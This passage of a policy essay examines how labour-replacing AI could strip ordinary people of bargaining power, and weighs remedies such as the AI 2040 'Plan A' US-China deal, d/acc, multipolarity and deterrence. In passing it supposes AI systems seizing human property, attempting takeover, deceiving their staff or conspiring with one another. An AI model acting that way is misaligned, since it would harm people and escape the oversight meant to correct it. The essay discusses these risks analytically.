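In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. We have only his word for how well this works, but it is plausible while companies compete for a small number of researchers.

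In most of these examples, people used their positions inside large organisations. That still counts as individual leverage, because Coxon had no army or fortune and Amodei could have said nothing. But very few people have such positions, and theirs did not give them power over governments. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The staff's influence may also be short-lived, because their employers are trying to automate the research that makes them hard to replace.

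## What people can bargain with once AI does the work

AI researchers can put pressure on their employers because they are hard to replace. Most people also have some power to ask for better wages, schools or government, because employers need their work and states need their taxes. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that labour-replacing AI would end this dependence on people even if it made the world extremely rich. Laine had published the core of the argument in December 2024 as L Rudolf L.

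Take a talented, ambitious young woman who owns nothing. Drago and Laine make three claims about her prospects once AI does almost every job better and more cheaply than people:

1. Money will buy results more directly, so rich people will no longer need her talent.
2. Her work will give her little bargaining power, and the usual routes from obscurity to great success will narrow.
3. Governments are unlikely to redistribute enough wealth to put her on an equal footing.

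If all three are true, people who own a lot of capital when AI takes over most work will keep their advantage permanently. Capital here means factories, data centres and software, and the money to pay for them.

### Buying talent

At present, a talented founder can bargain with investors because talent is hard to buy. Investors often can't recognise it in a field they don't know. Exceptional people are also rare, and many of them care more about a project than about their pay. The Wright brothers financed their experiments from their bicycle shop and flew before Samuel Langley, who had money from the US War Department. Investors let founders keep large stakes in their companies because money alone would not produce the same result.

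AI would remove these obstacles. Anyone with enough chips could copy a model that excels at research, competition would keep the price low, and the model would do dull work that a brilliant mathematician would refuse.

Cheap talent would help the young woman too. With $1,000 of savings, she might buy work that costs $100,000 today. But someone with $1 million could buy a thousand times as much, and she would no longer have a skill that made up for the difference. The first claim is sound as long as AI is as good as the best people, including at choosing what to work on.

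### Six routes to the top

AI currently helps start-up founders because it lets them build a product with very few employees. Drago and Laine think this could reverse once AI can also run the company. A venture capital fund could then pay for hundreds of start-ups staffed only by AI and would have no reason to give a human founder a share.

Some people think human achievement in the hard sciences may end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Keynes and Hayek owed much of their influence to their views of the world, which nobody can check in the same way. But thinkers of their ability were also rare. If AI produced thousands of persuasive ideologies, a person's might get no attention.

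Laine's first version also covered religion. He thought founding a new religion would be like selling any other set of ideas, while rising within an established one would be more like politics.

Conquest has offered individuals few opportunities since Napoleon, because a modern army needs a large industrial base. A clever commander with cheap drones or a coup leader with automated forces might be an exception, but few people would want either to remain possible.

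Politics may change the least of the six routes. Voters probably want human representatives, and politicians make the rules about what AI may do. Cheaper campaigning could help a candidate without money, unless her rivals can afford much better AI. Politics also matters more than the other five routes combined, because a legislature can tax every fortune in the country, while an entrepreneur can change an industry. Society remains open to people without capital if they can still win office and the office still carries real power.

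Drago and Laine doubt that governments would use that power. They cite Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017), which attributes past large falls in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and epidemics, and hardly any to peaceful politics. Gaps between countries might also become harder to close, since a state that lives on AI revenue has little reason to share it with foreigners or to admit immigrants whose work it doesn't need.

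In their best case, the future resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can change anything beyond their own circle. A family might owe its rank to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, a few trillionaires establish a permanent aristocracy. Such a society might look dynamic from the inside, because owners could still gain and lose fortunes by betting on different technologies, but people who started with nothing would have no way to rise.

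### Oil and taxpayers

The name "intelligence curse" comes from a comparison with oil. Most governments rely on taxes, so they gain when their citizens become more productive. Suppose that educating a child costs the state $150,000 and raises the tax she will pay over her life by $250,000. Even a ruler who cares nothing for her gains $100,000 by educating her. If AI makes her work worthless, he loses the $150,000 he spends on her education.

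A ruler with plenty of oil already depends less on his subjects. He can manage without their taxes, and he may prefer that they lack the education that would help them make demands. Political scientists use the term *rentier states* for countries that live mainly on such income. These countries tend to grow more slowly and treat their people worse than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the *resource curse*.

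The evidence on oil and democracy is less settled than the comparison suggests. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross reported that oil states were about 50 per cent more likely to have autocratic rulers than other states. But they may have been less democratic before anyone found oil. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that the countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the profits that had gone to foreign oil companies.

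If Ross and Andersen are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. An AI company that kept most of its profits would not free the government from relying on taxpayers, though the company might become very powerful. In 2022, taxes on corporate profits made up an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue across the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine regard a large rise in that share as a warning sign, because it would mean governments were coming to depend on AI companies instead of workers.

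Some rulers with oil wealth still provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who ruled for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by the fear of revolt, which led some rulers to build welfare states. Surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear, and even without them, rulers can return to repression once the danger has passed.

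Norway escaped the curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

Norway is the best evidence that citizens can keep control of a state that has a source of income other than their taxes. But only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue comes from oil, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norway also needs its people as soldiers, nurses and civil servants.

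### A state that doesn't need a bargain

In his September 2026 essay on states that could live on data-centre revenue, Dean Ball describes the modern state as the result of a long bargain between rulers, owners and the public. He thinks the public might soon have little or no part in that bargain. Like Hadshar, he thinks this could happen even if elections continue.

Ball takes his remedy from the American founders. Borrowing from Newton's physics, they thought people were drawn to power as planets are drawn to the sun, so they set powerful institutions against one another rather than scattering power as widely as possible. Ball likewise opposes both control of the economy by one or a few companies and a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands. He wants individuals to keep broad control over the AI they use, even if that means somewhat less security and growth. He also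 wants courts to be able to trace an AI's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation, while people could still use AI anonymously in many settings.

Checks between powerful institutions protect the public only if some of those institutions need its support, and rivalry between states could even make things worse. Drago and Laine borrow an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a study by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce and its weapons favoured a small elite in chariots, but iron was common enough to arm whole armies, so power spread more widely. Industrial states likewise had to educate their workers to keep up with their neighbours. If a state's strength comes to depend on AI, a government that spends its revenue on its citizens may fall behind one that spends it on chips. The ruler of a unipolar world would have no rival to fear and could be generous, but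 nobody could force him to be.

### Two savers after wages disappear

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more and earn better returns, so inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments redistribute wealth. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI and robots can replace all labour.

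Capital and labour have so far needed each other. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so extra capital earns less and less, while the workers who use it become more valuable. Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If capital and labour each earn what they add to output, then

capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

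where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and the amount of capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 5 per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to about 61 per cent.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, are well below 1 for the economy so far, as Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that supports this for the United States. But a robot that can do any job doesn't need a worker beside it. Adding more robots would then hardly reduce the value of each one, and almost all income would eventually go to their owners.

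The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. In practice it would probably become even more unequal, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which gain little from automation, and the bottom half of American households owns only 1 per cent of shares. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an illustrative Gini coefficient for income in such a future, compared with the highest national figure on record of 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

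Inequality could keep rising after that. Suppose two people each own $1 million, earn a 20 per cent annual return and have no wages. If one reinvests 90 per cent of her income and the other 50 per cent, their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Saver who reinvests 90% | Saver who reinvests 50% | First saver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 10 | $5.2 million | $2.6 million | 67% |
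| 30 | $143 million | $17 million | 89% |
| 50 | $3,927 million | $117 million | 97% |

In today's economy, the second saver could partly recover by working, and as capital accumulated, returns would fall and his wages would rise. None of this would happen after full automation. The gap would widen even faster if the larger fortune earned a higher return, which is likely, because some of the best investments are open only to large investors.

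After 50 years the second saver can spend nearly $12 million a year, so he is not poor. The young woman who started with nothing still has nothing to reinvest. Poor countries would have the same problem. They have been able to catch up with rich countries by importing machines that made their workers more productive, but importing machines would no longer help them catch up if the machines needed no workers.

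### Who would own the machines

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that this conclusion follows from its assumptions but thinks several of them are absurd. Humans would have to remain the main owners of capital and invest it sensibly in a world of far more capable minds, and others would have to keep respecting their property, however large it grew.

AIs that could own property would probably invest better than people and gradually acquire most of the capital. If the law forbade them to own anything, they would find it hard to trade. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that ownership would make people safer, because AIs with property would have something to lose from a revolution. Each AI might also fear losing its own property next if seizing property became normal. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he explains that humans could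 then live entirely on their investments.

Mowshowitz replies that AIs could agree to take human property while respecting one another's. Rulers and majorities have often done this to wealthy groups that had no political power. Assadi's argument is strongest when nobody can tell who the next victim would be, but it might be easy to draw a line between humans and AIs.

### When the owners lose control too

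Drago and Laine fear a permanent human aristocracy, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the owners would keep control for long. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they distinguish two ways in which people keep an economy or a state working in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting. The other, which is easy to overlook, is the influence people have because every institution needs their work and decisions.

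The coffee trade illustrates the second kind. Farmers, shippers and baristas mostly work for their own benefit, but customers get coffee because they can pay for it, and most of them earn their money by working. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of total spending, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. If AI takes over the work, workers lose that income and the power it gives them to decide what the economy produces.

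Owners could in principle make the decisions that workers make now. But AI systems would also choose suppliers, investments and staff, faster and on a larger scale than any owner could check, and owners who tried to check them would lose out to competitors. People might also lose their skills before AI could fully replace them, because a company has little reason to train an accountant whose job it expects to automate in five years.

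Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food. The first could gradually turn into the second. The researchers say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

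*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a weakness, because millions of people losing their incomes could lead to a financial crash, mass strikes or a new government that restricted AI, any of which might interrupt that progress. Such scenarios are more convincing if most people remain comfortable and so have less reason to resist.

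Gradual disempowerment also depends on competition. A government that controlled the whole world would have no rivals to lose to, so it could keep people in charge of companies even if that made them slower and less efficient. Such a singleton might prevent this disempowerment, but it could leave everyone else at the mercy of whoever controlled it.

### What people would still have

The first defence is that AI may not replace everyone soon. Trammell and Patel point out that if people remained essential for some important work, demand for them could rise sharply and wages could take a larger share of income. In a survey they cite, 2,778 AI researchers gave a combined median date of just after 2100 for machines able to do all human work, with a 25 per cent chance by 2058. The survey was done in 2023, before the AI agents of 2026, so its forecasts are now weak evidence. Even so, people could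 keep doing physical work for years after AI takes over office work, which would give them time to use their remaining bargaining power.

Owners of capital may also disagree with one another. As AI workers become plentiful, profits should move to whatever remains scarce, such as chips, electricity or rare minerals, and their owners have different interests. Supermarkets and advertising companies need customers with money, so they might support a basic income that a chip maker would oppose. But these companies will lose influence as their customers lose income, so they would be useful allies only if they acted early.

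Shares would protect people who own them, but 42 per cent of Americans own none. Votes are much more evenly spread. Trammell and Patel argue that a democracy could redistribute income more easily than it does today, because it would no longer need to reward hard work and because voters regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Mowshowitz adds that a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort if output were vast enough. A 1 per cent tax on the incomes of the two savers in the table would raise $4,000 in the first year. After 50 years it would raise about $8 million, enough to give $100,000 each to 80 people who own no capital.

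Limiting inequality would take much higher taxes, and owners could avoid these by investing abroad. At a return of 5 per cent, an investor who put all new investment into a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax one. At 100 per cent, a year would be enough. Trammell and Patel therefore think only a worldwide tax would work. Rival powers would find it hard to agree on one, but a world government could impose it.

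They suggest that people could also keep some power through their ability to cause harm, since a person able to release a virus has to be taken seriously. They don't recommend blackmail, but think a society could find some milder way to give everyone a real say. In a comment on their essay, Jan Kulveit objected that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. The threat would also give governments Bostrom's reason for watching everyone, so it would be more likely to reduce people's freedom than to protect it.

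Of Drago and Laine's three claims, the second matters most, especially the step from losing economic value to losing political power. If citizens kept control of the state, they could tax the owners of AI, and it would matter much less that money could buy talent. Without that control, they would keep their shares and legal rights only as long as whoever commanded the machines chose to respect them.

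The evidence for that step is suggestive but incomplete. Democracies survived when states stopped needing mass armies, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But in both cases the government still needed people for almost everything else. Labour-replacing AI could end the need for workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers within a short time. People could win a guaranteed share of AI income, and write it into a constitution, much more easily while a general strike can still stop the economy.

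## Plan A and defensive acceleration

Citizens could protect their bargaining power more easily if AI took twenty years to replace their work instead of two. Plan A would gain some of that time through a deal in which the United States and China slow AI research and inspect each other's data centres. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, mostly doesn't rely on such deals. Its supporters want vaccines, secure software and other protective technologies to improve fast enough to keep people safe without a central authority.

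### How Plan A would work

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes what they think governments should do, not what they expect. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can use a delay to prepare for it.

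An American president proposes the deal when an intelligence explosion seems close. China accepts because its leaders share some of his fears and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie suits them. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes three steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

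1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
2. They find the existing chips by using sales records and by looking for data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment is not ready, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo put the initial cost at less than $10 billion and said the equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

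Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies and could see what the other governments allowed. There would be no global regulator, unlike in the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body ownership of dangerous facilities. The Consortium of participating governments would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part in making chips. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials were in constant contact even though Soviet spies were working inside the Manhattan Project.

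The deal could also let each side destroy the data centres that the other built after it began. Each might hold a kill switch for its rival's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the buildings without killing anyone. If the deal collapsed, destroying the new data centres would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had at the start. Without this arrangement, they would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much.

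| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028–29 | The American president decides whether to seek a deal |
| 2030 | The inspection system is ready |
| 2032–33 | Economic growth reaches about 85 per cent a year |
| Mid-2030s | Governments halt development at AI that outperforms the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest |
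| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives |

Alexander gives three reasons not to wait much longer. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A government that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips could eventually build a dangerous AI with them, though AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university could train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not watch every university.

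To prevent rule by a few, developers would have to publish their training methods and the values they give their models. This would make it harder to hide a loyalty that could help a coup. Published research and slower progress would also let companies in several countries catch up, so no president or chief executive would control the only expert AI workforce.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

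### Why a race may be dangerous

The argument for coordination is that competitors neglect safety in order to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this mathematically.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

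A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each cuts its precautions until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra danger. At that point no team can gain by changing its choice alone, and

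s = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because skill then matters more to the result than cutting corners does.

The table uses the model's formulas to work out the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
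| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because teams learn when cutting corners would help them. A team that discovers it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival also has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, with μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

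This is a warning for Plan A, which would make research public and show every developer how close its rivals were. But the plan also has governments set safety limits, so developers could not choose *s* freely. Going by the model, the race could become more dangerous if governments kept research public but failed to enforce the limits.

The model is less useful for deciding whether one power is better than several, because it counts any working AI as a success, even if a tyrant controls it. A team with no rivals looks perfectly safe in the model because it has no reason to skimp on safety.

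Bostrom's case for a singleton is broader. He argued in his 2005 note that a singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers might never solve, such as arms races. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he worried that competition might favour minds that did nothing but work, without friendship, art or play. Anyone who refused to become like that would lose the competition, but a singleton could forbid the change for everyone. He is right that only an authority with no rivals could reliably enforce such a rule, but having that power doesn't give the authority a reason to make the rule.

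### Who would decide under Plan A

Plan A includes an example of how the Consortium would settle a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators want a ban, and the US president calls Xi Jinping. The two leaders threaten each other and bargain until both agree to a ban. In general, the Consortium prohibits whatever most countries consider unsafe, giving more weight to countries with more bargaining power.

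The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that being able to cripple each other's economies doesn't give governments a way to settle disputes. The World Trade Organization has rules for this, so that the strongest country doesn't always win. Without such rules, every disagreement might become a new Cuban missile crisis. A country that depended less on AI chips could also threaten to destroy everyone's chips to get its way on something unrelated. The warning of an intelligence explosion might be less clear than a radar detection of a nuclear launch, because it might come from experts who disagreed with one another.

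One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present race, and that they would gladly adopt a better procedure. This is a fair defence of signing the deal if the race is as dangerous as they think, but it gives no reason for a government that doubts the danger to put its economy at a rival's mercy.

The critique also gives reasons to doubt that China would feel the need to sign. China leads in electricity generation, batteries and industrial robots, and may not believe that trailing by a few months in AI could be fatal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman adds that the Communist Party sees AI as a way to strengthen the state, so AI could concentrate power inside China even while China trailed other countries. Plan A's author answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason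 to want a deal. That is true, but neither government would want a deal if both expected to win.

Surveillance may be the most serious problem for individuals. Inspectors would have physical access to unencrypted data in the data centres, and almost everything people did would pass through those machines. Plan A would reserve some computing power for services that keep no record of what users ask, but cap it at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The cap would be 100 million for services with partial protection and 100 billion for those with none. If the world used these allowances in full, about one-millionth of its AI computing power would be fully private. Plan A would also ban more advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid surveillance by running a strong model themselves.

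The author replied that surveillance would probably be worse under the other proposed plans, except perhaps a long global halt to AI development, and that Plan A would still work with far more private computing and no ban on open weights. Another participant pointed out that any governments able to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version without the privacy rules, and would have reason to prefer it. The author answered that several governments, some of them democratic, would still be much better than one dictator. This defends the plan against the charge that it creates a singleton, but citizens could still have little individual leverage in every participating country.

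### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin wrote the essay in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He agreed that most technology makes life better but thought AI needed unusual care. He also distrusted plans that meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained).

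He starts from geography. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that island powers protected by the sea were more likely to become free, democratic and open to trade, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Technology might make the whole world more like an island. His examples cover several kinds of threat:

- *Disease:* air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that many laboratories can make.
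- *Cyberattack:* programs with a mathematical proof that they lack certain flaws, and zero-knowledge proofs, with which people can prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.
- *Misinformation:* prediction markets and Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows a correction only if users who usually disagree both find it helpful.
- *Physical attack and disaster:* local sources of power and communication that keep working when central ones fail.

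Some of this already works. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, describes seL4, an operating system core that gives each component access only to what it needs. Mathematicians can prove that it keeps the components apart, and vehicles running on it withstood hackers in a test by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

But defence does not always decentralise power. The *trace italienne* was purely defensive, yet it favoured large states because only they could afford it. Security at home doesn't make a country peaceful either. The sea protected Britain while the East India Company conquered much of India. D/acc would help individuals most where the protection is cheap enough for a household or small town to own, such as an air filter.

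Critics expect d/acc to fail against weapons that are much easier to use than to defend against. Bostrom's vulnerable-world argument applies to any such weapon, and Kokotajlo thinks engineered diseases may be one. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario has the leading AI advance very quickly while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if AI can cure most diseases, it can probably also help people detect and block new ones. This is plausible in the long run, but in the short run an attacker needs only one disease that works, while defenders have to install filters and lamps in millions of buildings.

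Superintelligence is harder to fit into d/acc. One idea is to have so many AI developers that none gets far ahead. Buterin worried that this balance would be inherently unstable, because Ethereum's developers have had to work constantly to stop a few large participants from dominating the network. In nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI to letting any single group monopolise it. His followers are not a representative sample, but their preference is close to what Plan A promises.

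By January 2025 Buterin had decided that accelerating defence might not be enough. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) proposed making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would accept a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies gave their approval every week. The approval would cover all machines or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off only a rival's machines.

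This amendment gives three bodies the power to stop almost all advanced AI, and governments would need to track chips much as they would under Plan A. But these bodies would have far less control than Plan A's inspectors, because they could not read users' data or approve one company's research and forbid another's. Plan A, in turn, borrows d/acc measures for the early 2030s of its scenario, and one co-author suggested that these might hold off engineered pandemics even if open-weight models remained legal.

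### The case for many centres

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that a world with many powerful AIs would be dangerous. More people could attack civilisation, an AI might attempt a takeover at any time, and competitors could get stuck in situations that harmed all of them. But the essay gives a longer list of dangers in putting one organisation in charge, including these:

- It could fix its own values in place permanently.
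- Ruthless people would compete to lead it.
- A single accident or theft could be catastrophic.
- An AI that deceived its staff would face no independent testers.
- Rivals might start a war to prevent it from taking control.

Nobody outside a world authority could correct its mistakes, which makes several of these dangers worse. The officials who made a mistake would also decide whether to investigate it.

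If there were several developers, their AI systems could also check one another, as Naam suggests. Two systems with unrelated designs would find it harder to conspire than two copies of one model. This protection would be weaker if developers all trained their models in similar ways, as Cotra expects them to.

Another argument for diversity is that we may be wrong about important moral questions, as slave-owning societies were, and a world with many moral traditions is more likely to contain people who notice. Groups with different values can also trade. If one group cares mostly about preserving wilderness on Earth and another about settling space, each can have most of what it wants. But diversity protects bad values too, and a world with no common authority might be unable to stop a state from torturing its own people or conscious machines.

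Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers a smaller version of the choice, which is whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build human-level AI. It concludes that merging would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, but calls this judgement very uncertain.

The dangers that the two sides fear last for different lengths of time. Racing is most dangerous in the years when developers are building superintelligence, while a bad singleton might last indefinitely. That favours a temporary arrangement such as Plan A's over a permanent world authority, provided that the governments give up their emergency powers afterwards. Plan A's kill switches help with this only partly, because each government can use them to reverse the other's progress but citizens have none.

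### Deterrence and law

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that powers might restrain one another without a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. They suggest making the rules of escalation clear and building data centres far from cities.

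Plan A's kill switches serve a similar purpose to the sabotage threats that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, but governments would install them by agreement. Deterrence by sabotage requires less trust, since a state can threaten it without anyone's permission. But it depends more on spies noticing a dangerous project in time, and a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers. Successful deterrence would preserve several top powers, but each could still use AI to control its own citizens.

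Others, such as Dean Ball, who wants powerful institutions to check one another, would start with national laws. Kokotajlo now also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese developers largely build on American progress, he expects this to slow both countries. He suggests making companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. He also suggests limiting how far a company's internal models can be ahead of those it sells, which *Is it Actually a Deal?* supports despite opposing Plan A as a whole. Such a limit would narrow the gap between insiders and the public without giving foreign inspectors access to anyone's data.

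### What governments had agreed by December 2026

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the agreement one of the summit's most important results but expects disputes about each side's intentions, access and verification. In September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China.

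Several experts want the talks to stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical advice on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI, and keeping export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. It says each delegation should include technical experts as well as senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) similarly proposes "AI safety in parallel", which it presents as modest but vital. IFP, an American think tank, would go further and use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. That would give governments the option of something like Plan A without committing them to it.

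The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and it leaves AI companies' boards in charge of audits. Neither the accord nor the dialogue limits the pace of research, locates chips or lets one country inspect another's data centres, so together they contain almost none of Plan A. They are not much closer to d/acc. An incident channel may help governments react to an attack, but it doesn't put filters in buildings, repair software or give ordinary people better ways to protect themselves.

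Supporters of Plan A disagree about what AI companies should do before a deal is reached. Alexander opposes asking the most careful companies to stop on their own, because if no deal came, less careful ones would build superintelligence instead. Zvi Mowshowitz answers that people should generally stop building something that might kill everyone, and that researchers who resign and say why make a deal more likely. Alexander's worry is strongest if careful companies would build a safer superintelligence, but outsiders have little way to check that without Plan A's inspections.
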